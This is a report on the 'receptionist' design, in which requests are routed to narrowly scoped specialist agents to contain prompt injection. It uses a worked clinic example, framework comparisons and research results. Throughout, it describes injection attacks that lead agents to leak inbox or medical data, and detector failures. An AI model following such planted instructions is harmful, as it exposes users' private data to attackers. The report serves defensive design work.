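# The receptionist design: routing requests to narrowly scoped AI agents as a security measure

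## What the receptionist design is and what it is meant to prevent

In the receptionist design, an AI assistant is made up of several agents instead of one. An agent or program called the receptionist receives every request and decides which specialist should get it. Each specialist is an agent built for one kind of task, with its own instructions, data and tools. The receptionist passes on the request with a brief, which is whatever text or data the specialist needs to start work. The design is meant to ensure that a specialist can see and do little if an attacker tricks it or it malfunctions.

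Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about leave, files expense claims and resets passwords. If the assistant is a single agent, it needs access to the personnel records, the finance system and the account directory. Under the receptionist design, a question about leave goes to a specialist agent that can only look up leave balances. Software outside the model enforces this limit, called the specialist's scope, so it holds even when the model outputs a request to do something else.

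### Agents, context and prompt injection

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The tools are functions that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. The agent works in a loop in which the model's output names a tool, the software runs it and returns the result to the model as text, and the model uses that text to produce its next step.

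A model's context is all the text it has before it at a given moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result so far. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that these reach the model as one continuous sequence, and that only markers in the text show which part is which. The model's architecture does not keep them apart.

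Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places hostile instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions in as a user. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in a document, record or web page that the agent opens while working. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV, and the system approves the applicant for interview. An agent following an attacker's instructions in this way is a compromised agent.

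David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because security professionals kept comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. SQL injection can be properly fixed with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. The same kind of fix can't be applied to an LLM, because it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

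Telling the agent to ignore everything it reads would not work either, because users leave many decisions open, such as which bill to pay or which message to send, and the agent has to make them using what it finds. *ARGUS* (2026) lists its sources as tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills and messages from other agents, some of which an attacker can write to.

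### What an attacker gets from a single agent

According to David C, designers of a system that calls tools based on an LLM's output should expect the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In this report, an agent's exposure means all the data and tools that an attacker who compromised it could reach, directly or through other agents. If an agent holds every tool and every record, its exposure includes all of them, whether the injection arrived in a forged invoice or a forged letter from the chief executive.

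The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the point with an email agent. A message from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that make the agent collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This works only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send messages out, a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". A designer can prevent the theft by dividing these abilities among several specialist agents so that none has all three, though the Forum warns that restricting an agent's scope may also make it less useful.

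A confused agent is one that acts wrongly without anybody attacking it. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with one app for diagnosing symptoms and another for booking travel, both of which ask for "personal data". A model that serves both from a shared memory may give the travel app the details it collected for the medical one. A travel specialist that never receives the medical details cannot leak them. But splitting an assistant into specialists can also create confusion, because a specialist may get the wrong request or lack a fact it needs.

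### Why detection is not enough

Limiting the damage from injections would matter much less if software could reliably spot them before the model read them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two detectors, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The two emails in each pair had the same professional text except for one clause. In one email, the clause falsely claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to act. In the other, it was neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The detectors had to tell the two emails apart.

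The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email containing the false claim higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

The test was deliberately hard. The emails avoided the stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise, and words like "assistant" appeared in both versions, so the detectors couldn't rely on vocabulary. They also received only the email, without the user's instruction, which determines whether a reply is authorised. The result shows that an ordinary business email containing one false statement gives these detectors almost no evidence of an attack. It leaves open how well they detect cruder attacks.

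Training the model to resist prompt injection did not help on these emails. When the user had asked only for a summary or some other read-only task, the open model Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign-70B, a version with that training, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. Against a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original emails had an attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal) of only 0.67% across 150 scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second model rewrite the emails over up to 15 rounds, using feedback on each failed attempt, and the rate rose to 96.7%.

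They also give a short proof that some errors are unavoidable. Suppose two situations look identical to an agent, but the action is appropriate in one, while in the other an attacker has manufactured the same appearance. Since the agent has the same information in both, it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. The proof applies only where the agent cannot check which situation it is in. A trusted record of who approved what would remove the ambiguity for that action.

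Limiting an agent's scope is attractive because it works without resolving the ambiguity about what is authorised. An agent with no tool for sending email can't send any, whatever it has come to treat as authorised. But it also can't send the replies the user would have wanted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to isolation in general, arguing that an agent cut off from outside content will ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones. Narrow scope avoids this drawback only when the agent's job doesn't require the missing tool.

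### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The idea of limiting damage in advance is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused. They illustrated divided authority with an airline, where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights.

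Specialists in the receptionist design divide authority in much the same way. But another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles counts against the receptionist itself. They advise designers to minimise mechanisms that all users share and depend on, because each one could carry information between users. The receptionist is such a mechanism, since every request passes through it. If it keeps a history of earlier conversations, data from one can end up in the brief for another.

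The other old idea is the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code for the machine, had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its operator and its user, but no way of specifying which authority it was using for which file.

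A specialist agent is in the same position, because it acts on text from whoever made the request with permissions from whoever runs the system. Narrower permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing file but not the statistics file, which the compiler had to be able to write to and which a user could just as easily have named. Narrowing an agent's scope likewise leaves everything within that scope open to misuse. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would use the user's token for the user's output and its own for the statistics. David C accepts that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed in this kind of way, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix.

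He also endorses a stricter rule, which came out of an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This can forbid actions that least privilege allows. An expenses specialist might need to read suppliers' invoices and approve payments to do its job, but under the stricter rule it could not approve anything while it had a supplier's text in its context.

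### Where the name and the claim come from

The name "receptionist" originated outside security. Sébastien Dubois's undated note *Receptionist AI Design Pattern* describes a receptionist LLM that routes users' inputs to specialised LLMs, and credits Matt Pocock, citing his short video. It lists performance, cost, clarity, scalability and ease of maintenance as benefits. Dubois adds that loading less context lowers the risk of hallucination (false output). His longer entry with the same title gives the alternative names "router agent" and "dispatcher" and, like the note, does not mention security.

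Others had used the word before. nalbion (2023), in *Receptionist routes to the best agent for initial user input*, proposed one for GPT Pilot, a tool in which agents write software, so that trivial requests could skip the planning agent and go straight to the coding agent. The aim was routing. Much earlier, Hewitt, Reinhardt and colleagues (1984), in *Linguistic support of receptionists for shared resources*, gave the name to components that schedule access to something like a shared financial account and protect it from unauthorised or accidental use. That is closer to the security sense, but no link between it and Pocock's pattern is apparent. (Products sold as "AI receptionists", such as Solvea's, which answer customers' enquiries and book appointments, are something else.)

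Searches found no original statement of the security claim under the name "receptionist", but the claim appears under other names. Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023 separated the model that reads untrusted text from the model that takes privileged actions, though it divided the work by trust rather than by kind of task. The earliest statement found for a system that routes requests to isolated specialists is from March 2024, when Wu and colleagues argued that confining each app to its own environment, with its own model, reduces the attack surface by design. *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, from the vendor ConductorOne, makes the claim most bluntly, asserting that a narrow agent, even when fully compromised, "has nowhere to go". It describes ConductorOne's own product and reports no test.

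### Receptionists and orchestrators

A receptionist only routes requests, while an orchestrator splits a task into parts, instructs several specialists and combines their results. The two look alike in a diagram, with one box in the middle and several around it, and writers on the subject often do not distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues' system is closer to an orchestrator. Its central hub passes the user's query to isolated apps, as a receptionist would, but according to *ACE* (2025), a paper on a competing architecture, one model in the hub also writes a multi-step plan and a second carries it out. Each time an app returns a result, the hub adds it to the second model's prompt, along with the original query and any earlier context. Text from an untrusted app thus enters the context of the component that directs all the others. A receptionist avoids this if it picks a specialist and lets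 it answer the user directly, because it never reads the specialist's output.

Real systems can shift gradually from one to the other. In what Dubois calls agent chaining, the receptionist checks each specialist's output for suggestions of further work and calls the next agent automatically. Rules forbid loops and cap the chain at, for example, three agents. These rules prevent endless chains, but a compromised specialist can still suggest where the work should go next. In the longer entry, the receptionist also answers simple queries itself and gives basic help when a specialist is unavailable. It needs some data of its own to do this, which increases its exposure.

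Most published experiments on separated agents test orchestrators. Their findings about a specialist's narrow scope should also apply to the receptionist design, because the limit works the same way wherever the task comes from. Their findings about hostile text passing back through the central agent apply only to receptionists that read what the specialists return.

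## How a request gets from the receptionist to a specialist

A medical clinic might let patients write to an AI assistant on its website. A receptionist agent receives every message and routes requests to four specialists that share no tools. The appointments specialist can read and change the calendar, the billing specialist can look up invoices and payments, the medical records specialist can read patients' files, and the outgoing mail specialist can send email from the clinic's address.

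A patient called Ana asks whether she can move Thursday's appointment to next week. Her request goes through seven steps:

1. The website passes her message to the receptionist, along with the channel it came through and the account she used.
2. Ordinary software checks who she is and stores her patient number where the agents can't change it.
3. The receptionist chooses the appointments specialist.
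4. The receptionist sends that specialist a brief, which here needs only Ana's question. Software adds her patient number.
5. The specialist finds her booking and moves it to a free slot on the following Tuesday.
6. The specialist returns the result, which could be just the new date and time.
7. Ana gets a reply, either from the specialist directly or from the receptionist.

The identity check comes before the choice of specialist because it determines which specialists Ana may reach. A guide from LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, recommends keeping a caller's identity and authentication status in structured session data, not only in the conversation history. But in the guide's sample code, the function that saves a caller's "verified" identity stores whatever name, date of birth and phone number the model supplies, without checking them against any record. The clinic would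 have to add that check in its own code or require a login.

Software can then open and close routes based on the result. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, each route in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can have a function that switches it on or off while the system is running. The clinic could use such a function to remove medical records from the receptionist's options until Ana has logged in. LangChain, which makes another agent framework, gives a similar example of a customer support system that collects a warranty number before it processes a refund.

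Some requests need two specialists. If Ana asks for her blood test results by email, only the records specialist can read the results and only the mail specialist can send email. If the receptionist relays the results, it becomes an orchestrator and her results enter its context. The records specialist could instead pass them directly to the mail specialist, with software filling in the address on Ana's file. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports rules about which agents can hand off to which others. In one of its examples, only the agent for returned goods can pass a customer to the refund agent. Without such rules, every agent in a handoff workflow can pass the conversation to every other.

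### Three kinds of router

The simplest receptionist is a program with no model that applies a fixed rule based on the channel or the sender, such as sending everything that arrives at the billing address to the billing specialist. The open-source assistant OpenClaw routes messages by rules like this. The program doesn't read the message, so nothing written in it can change where it goes. An attacker would have to forge the sender or pick a different channel. But a channel like the clinic's website carries every kind of request, so a fixed rule can't pick the right specialist unless the website makes Ana choose from a menu first.

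A more flexible receptionist uses a model but restricts its output to a short list of actions. Cheng, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGate*, describe a router that works this way. Its model receives the request, a list of candidate agents and, optionally, the conversation history or the state of the system. For each agent, the list gives a name, a description of what it can do and the arguments it needs, such as a date. The model then works in two stages. It first picks one of four actions:

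- call one agent, as for Ana's appointment
- plan a sequence of several agents, as for emailing her test results
- answer directly, as for a question about opening hours
- escalate, which means rejecting or deferring the request because of safety, privacy or authorisation, as when someone asks for another patient's file.

If the action is to call or plan, the model then names the agents and fills in their arguments. Otherwise it stops after the first stage.

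Ordinary code checks the output and changes the action to escalation if the request matches a predefined set of cues for sensitive content. When a stage fails, the code's defaults favour routing the request anyway. If the first stage fails and candidates are available, the code still calls an agent. If the second stage doesn't name a valid agent, the code picks the one whose description best matches the words of the request. A clinic might prefer to send these requests to a member of staff.

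To measure accuracy, Cheng and colleagues built 3,200 routing examples about services such as food delivery, flight booking and calendars, and set aside 400 for testing. They included deliberately difficult cases, such as agents with overlapping jobs. They compared AgentGate, running on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, with three alternatives:

| Router | Right action | Right agent | Escalation cases caught |
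|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 74% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Ranking agents by how well they match the request | 92.5% | 92.25% | 80% |
| Ordinary tool calling (Qwen2.5-7B) | 24% | 46% | 100% |
| AgentGate (Qwen2.5-7B) | 94.25% | 88% | 100% |

AgentGate chose the wrong agent about one time in eight, more often than the simpler ranking method. It was better at recognising requests that no agent should carry out; the ranking method missed a fifth of these. The test did not cover rules based on channel or sender, so the result for keyword rules doesn't apply to them.

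The low score for ordinary tool calling gives little idea of how well it routes requests when a developer has set it up properly, which matters because OpenAI's SDK presents each route to the model as a tool. The tool-calling router escalated every request that needed it, but only 24% of its escalations were correct, and it chose the right action 24% of the time. A router that escalated everything would get exactly these scores if 24% of the requests needed escalation.

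The choice of model also made a large difference. With Phi-3.5-mini, AgentGate chose the right agent 93% of the time but caught only 80% of escalation cases. With Llama2-7B, it chose the right agent about half the time. All the models were small enough to run on local hardware, so current frontier models would probably do better. Extra training seems to matter less than the two-stage structure. On a subset of the examples, Qwen2.5-7B without extra training chose both the right action and the right agent 98.4% of the time, and training it on routing examples lowered its accuracy at choosing agents to 93.75%.

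Cheng and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could word a request to reach a particular specialist. Restricting the router's output gives some protection because a manipulated router can still only pick from the list. But it may pick the wrong option, and the arguments it fills in can contain text from the attacker.

The least restricted receptionist writes the brief in its own words, and may also write out the specialist's name. LangChain's *Subagents* shows one routing tool that takes the name as free text and another that accepts only names from a fixed list. Both take the task description as free text, so restricting the destination doesn't restrict what the receptionist sends there. If a message to the clinic contains hostile instructions, the receptionist may rewrite them as part of the brief, and the specialist will receive them as its task.

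Some systems also let the model create the specialist. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes "inline agents", which the main agent defines when it hands out work. They are on by default in Anthropic's hosted agent service, and each one uses the main agent's tools. If a clinic left this setting on, its receptionist could create a billing specialist that the developers never wrote and whose scope was as wide as the receptionist's own.

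### Handoffs and calls

In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation and answers Ana directly. In a call, the specialist does a task and returns the result to the calling agent, which writes the reply. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes this as a choice of which agent is responsible for the final answer. The choice also affects how much the specialist sees, because a handoff often includes the conversation so far, while a call usually includes only the brief.

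Suppose Ana discussed a test result with the records specialist before asking about Thursday. If the handoff carries the whole conversation, the appointments specialist now has the test result in its context. Handoffs in OpenAI's SDK carry the whole conversation by default, and so do transfers in Google's Agent Development Kit, according to *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025).

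Microsoft's framework spreads the conversation further, sending every user message and every agent's reply to all the agents in the workflow, including those that have taken no part in it. It does not send them the contents of tool calls, but an agent's reply often repeats what a tool returned. Once the records specialist has told Ana her result, the billing specialist has it too. Restricting which agents can hand off to each other does not prevent this, because those rules only determine which agent can take over next.

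A handoff can instead pass through a filter. In OpenAI's SDK, a filter is a function that receives the history and returns the version the next agent will get. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. In Ana's case, that would remove the database's output but leave the sentence in which the records specialist told her the result, so the clinic would need to write a stricter filter. Google's kit has a setting that passes only a new prompt and none of the earlier history. In LiveKit's framework, a new agent starts with an empty context unless the developer passes something on, according to LiveKit's *Chat context*.

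When the receptionist calls a specialist, the specialist normally gets only the brief. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, according to *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent starts a new conversation, and the main agent passes it only a text prompt. The subagent also loads its own instructions and any shared project instruction files, but not the earlier conversation or tool results. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. Recent versions let the main agent start forks without any configuration, so a developer who relies on brief-only calls has to add a rule that forbids forks.

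There are good reasons to pass a specialist more than the brief. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* warns of "context collapse", in which each agent summarises the previous agent's summary until critical details are lost. Sending every agent the full conversation avoids this. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) says that routing a request once and forwarding it fails when the specialist has to ask the user something, needs help from another specialist, or finds that the request belongs elsewhere. If the appointments specialist offers Ana a Tuesday and she replies that Wednesday would be better, it must remember its own offer. It can do this by keeping its own conversation with her, without receiving the one she had about her test result.

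Defaults can also change between versions of the same framework. According to *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, a copy of release notes for OpenAI's SDK, version 0.6.0 changed the default handling of history at handoffs, and version 0.7.0 changed it back. A developer who depends on a particular behavior is safer setting it explicitly.

A call also brings the specialist's answer back into the receptionist's context. For Ana's appointment, a typed return is enough, since the answer can be one date and one time. But declaring a form for the answer does not make it a typed return. In LiveKit's sample code, a task that collects a date of birth returns a record whose date field accepts any text, so software would have to check that the field contained a date.

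Anthropic's SDK lets subagents return free text and scans it for patterns that look like instructions. If the text imitates one of the system's control tags or a marker for a new turn in the conversation, the software alters the imitation so that it no longer works. For some patterns, it also adds a line naming what it found. It never removes or rewords the rest, so a plainly worded request to send Ana's file to a stranger would reach the main agent intact.

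### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

The clinic's developers could instruct the billing specialist never to open medical files. This would make it less likely to open them, but text in a hostile invoice could cause it to ignore the instruction. If the specialist had no means of opening the files, it couldn't open them even then.

The frameworks' own examples include both limits that are only written in an agent's instructions and limits that the software enforces. In an example from OpenAI's Agents API, a hosted service, the main agent is instructed to have each subagent summarise one software release "using only its release notes". Only the instructions impose that restriction. Microsoft's homework assistant example likewise uses instructions to limit the history tutor to history. In Microsoft's customer support example, however, the order agent has a tool for checking orders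 and none for paying refunds. The developer can also make the software wait for a person's approval before it runs the refund tool. Anthropic notes that a developer can instruct an agent to describe its plan and wait for approval before starting a large job, but "nothing enforces this" because the system has no approval step at that point.

AWS's *Design principles*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, states that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary." It recommends least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, and separation of the agents' memory, tools and communication channels. In the clinic, this means giving each agent its own tool list, credentials and memory.

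A tool list determines which functions the software will run for a specialist. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that has tools for reading and searching but none for editing, so it can't change a file by accident. A broad tool on the list can weaken this protection. If the billing specialist can run arbitrary commands on a computer, it may be able to reach data it has no dedicated tool for.

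Credentials let the system that holds the data check requests as well. If the billing specialist connects to the clinic's database through an account that can read only invoices, the database will refuse a request for a medical file, whichever tool the request came through. The software can also take the patient number from the session data instead of letting the model supply it. The specialist then can't look up another patient's invoices, even if Ana asks it to in her message.

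Separate memory covers what the agents save, such as conversations, notes and files. If the records specialist saves a test result in a folder that the billing specialist can open, the billing specialist can read it despite the restriction on the database account.

A framework that gives each agent its own context doesn't necessarily separate any of these. In the beta feature that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes, each subagent has its own context, but every agent can use every tool in the request. The table shows the defaults for several systems:

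| System | Conversation the specialist gets | Tools, credentials and files |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | All of it | Tools set for each agent |
| OpenAI Agents API, subagent | Own context | Inherits external tools and their credentials; shares files |
| OpenAI multi-agent beta, subagent | Own context | All tools in the request |
| Anthropic Agent SDK, subagent | Only the brief, unless it is a fork | All tools available to subagents, unless the developer sets a list |
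| Anthropic hosted service, agent defined in advance | Own conversation | Own tools; shares files and stored credentials |
| Lin's account of Google's kit, transfer | All of the caller's working context | Own tools |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, handoff | All user and agent messages, but no tool contents | Tools set for each agent |
| LangChain, subagent | Only the query, in the basic example | Tools set for each agent |
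| LiveKit, handoff | None | Own tools; shares session data |

On either of the two OpenAI services with subagents, the clinic's four specialists would have separate conversations but the same access, so neither service matches the receptionist design. In the handoff frameworks, specialists can have narrow tools, but by default they receive conversations they don't need. On Anthropic's hosted service, a developer can restrict an agent's connections by declaring only the ones it needs, but must also turn off inline agents, which can't be limited this way.

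OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only when they materially improve something such as how well capabilities or policies are isolated. Splitting too early adds prompts to maintain and points that need approval, and it doesn't necessarily improve the result. By that standard, the clinic has a reason to separate medical records from billing, but little reason to use different agents for booking and cancelling appointments if both would use the same calendar account.

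### What the receptionist should hold

To route Ana's request, the receptionist needs her message, a description of each specialist, and the result of the identity check. It doesn't need access to the calendar, the invoices, the medical files or the mail account. If it answers simple questions itself, it can be limited to facts the clinic already publishes, such as its opening hours, so that an attacker gains nothing by extracting them.

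Follow-up messages make this harder. If Ana writes "could it be in the afternoon instead?", the message on its own doesn't show which specialist should get it. One solution is to let the receptionist keep the whole conversation. LangChain calls this kind of agent a supervisor, as opposed to a router, which typically classifies each request in a single step and keeps no record of the conversation. But a supervisor accumulates everything that patients and specialists have said. LangChain also describes a lighter solution, in which software stores the name of the active agent and sends the next message to it. Ana's follow-up would go straight to the appointments specialist, and the receptionist would be involved again only when that specialist handed the conversation back.

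The receptionist can also route an attachment without reading it. Google's kit keeps large files outside the context and, by default, shows an agent only a file's name and a summary until the agent uses a tool to load the contents. Lin recommends this mainly to save money and keep the context clear, but it would also improve security at the clinic. If Ana attached a letter from another hospital, a receptionist without the loading tool could send it to the records specialist without the letter's text ever entering its own context. The name and summary could still contain something hostile, though an attacker would have less text to work with.

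A receptionist that uses a model has to read the request, and anyone can write to the clinic. David C endorses a rule that a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied here, the rule sets a sensible limit, which is that the receptionist should be able to reach only the specialists the sender is entitled to use. The specialists should take the sender's identity from the session data. If they accept a statement in the brief that the patient has passed the identity check, an attacker who can influence the brief can also get past the check.

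## What limits on data and tools can guarantee by construction

Once software enforces each agent's scope, a designer can calculate the most that an attacker could reach by compromising any one agent. The designer assumes that an agent will follow any hostile instructions it reads, so the result holds regardless of how good the attack is or how poorly the model resists it.

### Calculating exposure

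Let Dᵢ be the data that agent *i* can read and Tᵢ the tools it can use. Draw an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* if *i*'s output can start or steer *j*. Agent *j* is reachable from *i* if a chain of arrows leads from *i* to *j*, and every agent counts as reachable from itself. The exposure of *i* is then:

*E*(*i*) = ⋃ (Dⱼ ∪ Tⱼ), over every agent *j* reachable from *i*

Dᵢ includes whatever is in the agent's context, as well as any databases it can query. If a handoff passes Ana's earlier conversation about her test result to the appointments specialist, the test result is part of that specialist's data.

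Suppose the clinic lets people add a note when they book, such as the reason for their visit. An attacker books an appointment and puts hostile instructions in the note. Later, Ana asks to move her own appointment, and the agent handling her request reads the attacker's note while looking for a free slot. What the attacker gains depends on how the clinic has connected its agents. (For now, assume that the tools work on any patient's records, not only Ana's.)

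If one agent does everything, it has access to the calendar, the invoices, the medical files and the mail account. The note can make it open patients' files and email them to the attacker.

If the clinic uses specialists with typed returns, the agent that reads the note can reach only the calendar. The date and time it returns can't carry instructions, so the attack can't spread from the appointments specialist to other agents. The attacker can still use the appointments specialist to cancel other people's appointments or give Ana the wrong time.

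If the specialists instead return free text to a receptionist that can call all of them, arrows run from the appointments specialist to the receptionist and from the receptionist to the other three specialists. The note makes the appointments specialist include a request for patients' files in its reply. The receptionist reads the reply, gets the files from the records specialist and has the mail specialist send them to the attacker.

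| Wiring | Agents reachable from the one that reads the note | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Itself | Calendar, invoices, medical files, mail |
| Specialists with typed returns | Appointments | Calendar |
| Specialists whose free text goes back to the receptionist | All five | Calendar, invoices, medical files, mail |

The free-text wiring is as exposed as the single agent, even though its specialists have the same tools and credentials as those in the typed wiring. Narrowing each specialist's scope therefore guarantees little unless the designer also controls what the specialists send back.

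Exposure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The attack on the free-text wiring works only if several models in a row follow the hostile instructions. Measuring how often that happens takes experiments, such as those with a pair of OpenClaw agents and with an attack called OMNI-LEAK.

### Scopes that shrink with each delegation

Software can also calculate a specialist's scope automatically when another agent gives it work. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a scope as four sets: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When an agent delegates, the software combines its scope with the one that the specialist's role allows:

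S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An intersection is never larger than the sets it combines, so permissions cannot grow as work passes down the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. Muruaga adds a budget for potential damage, and each agent inherits only what its predecessors have left unused. By induction, no agent can do more damage than the agent that delegated to it.

Issuing narrow credentials instead of passing on full authority can greatly reduce what a compromised sub-agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed on a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. When a broker issued credentials only for the delegated subtask, it could reach 1.5 on average. The simulation measured what the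 credentials permitted and did not test whether a model would fall for an attack.

These limits apply down the chain, but the attack on the clinic's free-text wiring moves up it. Muruaga assumes as a baseline that the attacker compromises a single agent. In the clinic, the note compromises the appointments specialist and then, through its reply, the receptionist, whose scope is wider. Muruaga's set of prohibited combinations could still stop the theft, because the software keeps a record of the whole session and could refuse to send any outside email once an agent had read a medical file.

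### The lethal trifecta

The rule against reading files and then sending email is one case of a more general rule against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users against creating this combination by mixing tools from different sources.

A designer can check that no agent that reads untrusted text has an exposure that includes both private data and a way to send data out. The clinic's single agent fails this test. The appointments specialist in the free-text wiring also fails, although it has neither medical files nor a mail tool of its own.

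The ability to send data out is easy to overlook. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or by giving the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen data. An ordinary reply can also leak data if the person asking is the attacker. For example, an appointments specialist that answers in free text could tell a stranger who else is coming to the clinic on Thursday.

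Checking each component separately doesn't catch leaks that arise only when components are combined. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) gives an example with two tool servers that both work correctly. One fetches web pages and the other opens local files. When the same agent uses both, text on a web page can lead it to read a private file and send the contents over the network.

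Shared files create the same problem between agents, since one agent can save private data to a file that another can read and send out. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of catching attacks that develop over several steps, using 12 attacks and 12 harmless workflows. An idealised policy that judged each action separately missed 4 of the attacks. A crude rule that tracked only whether untrusted data had entered the system rejected 83.3% of the harmless workflows. A ledger that recorded where the data in shared files came from stopped every attack and rejected none of the harmless workflows, though 12 of each is a small sample.

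Muruaga tested prohibited combinations by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a model that had already followed the attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. Attacks that misused a permitted action were harder to stop. Muruaga's software compared each action with the task the user had declared, which cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. It also blocked some legitimate work, and task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

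The trifecta covers only data theft, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extends it to attacks that change something. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following in a session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The clinic's appointments specialist breaks the rule even with typed returns, because it reads strangers' notes, sees when patients are coming in, and can change their bookings.

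One solution is to hide the notes from the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a booking assistant should see which times are free but not the descriptions of events. The clinic would lose little, because the agent doesn't need the notes to find a free slot. But many other jobs require an agent to read private data, understand outside content and take action. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the agents people want must have all three abilities, and that pilot projects fail when developers constrain agents too tightly.

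### Designs that cut the arrows

Even when an agent needs to read untrusted text, a designer can control what it passes to the agent that acts. *SPA* (2026) summarises two traditional computer security rules for such flows. The Bell–LaPadula rule protects confidentiality by keeping sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations. The Biba rule protects integrity by preventing untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs. The clinic needs both rules, because the attacker's note has to influence an action before any medical file can leak.

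The dual-model pattern applies the integrity rule to language models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divides an assistant into a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, it works like this:

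1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable and tells the model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as another variable.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show that variable to the user.

The clinic could use variables instead of passing free text to the receptionist. The receptionist would receive only the name of a variable containing the appointments specialist's reply, and software would show the text to Ana, so nothing in the reply could steer the receptionist. The reply could still mislead Ana, and Willison warns that such text might persuade users to copy out their own data. He also calls his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less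 pleasant to use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified another weakness in the pattern, which Willison (2025) explains with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never reads the hostile text.

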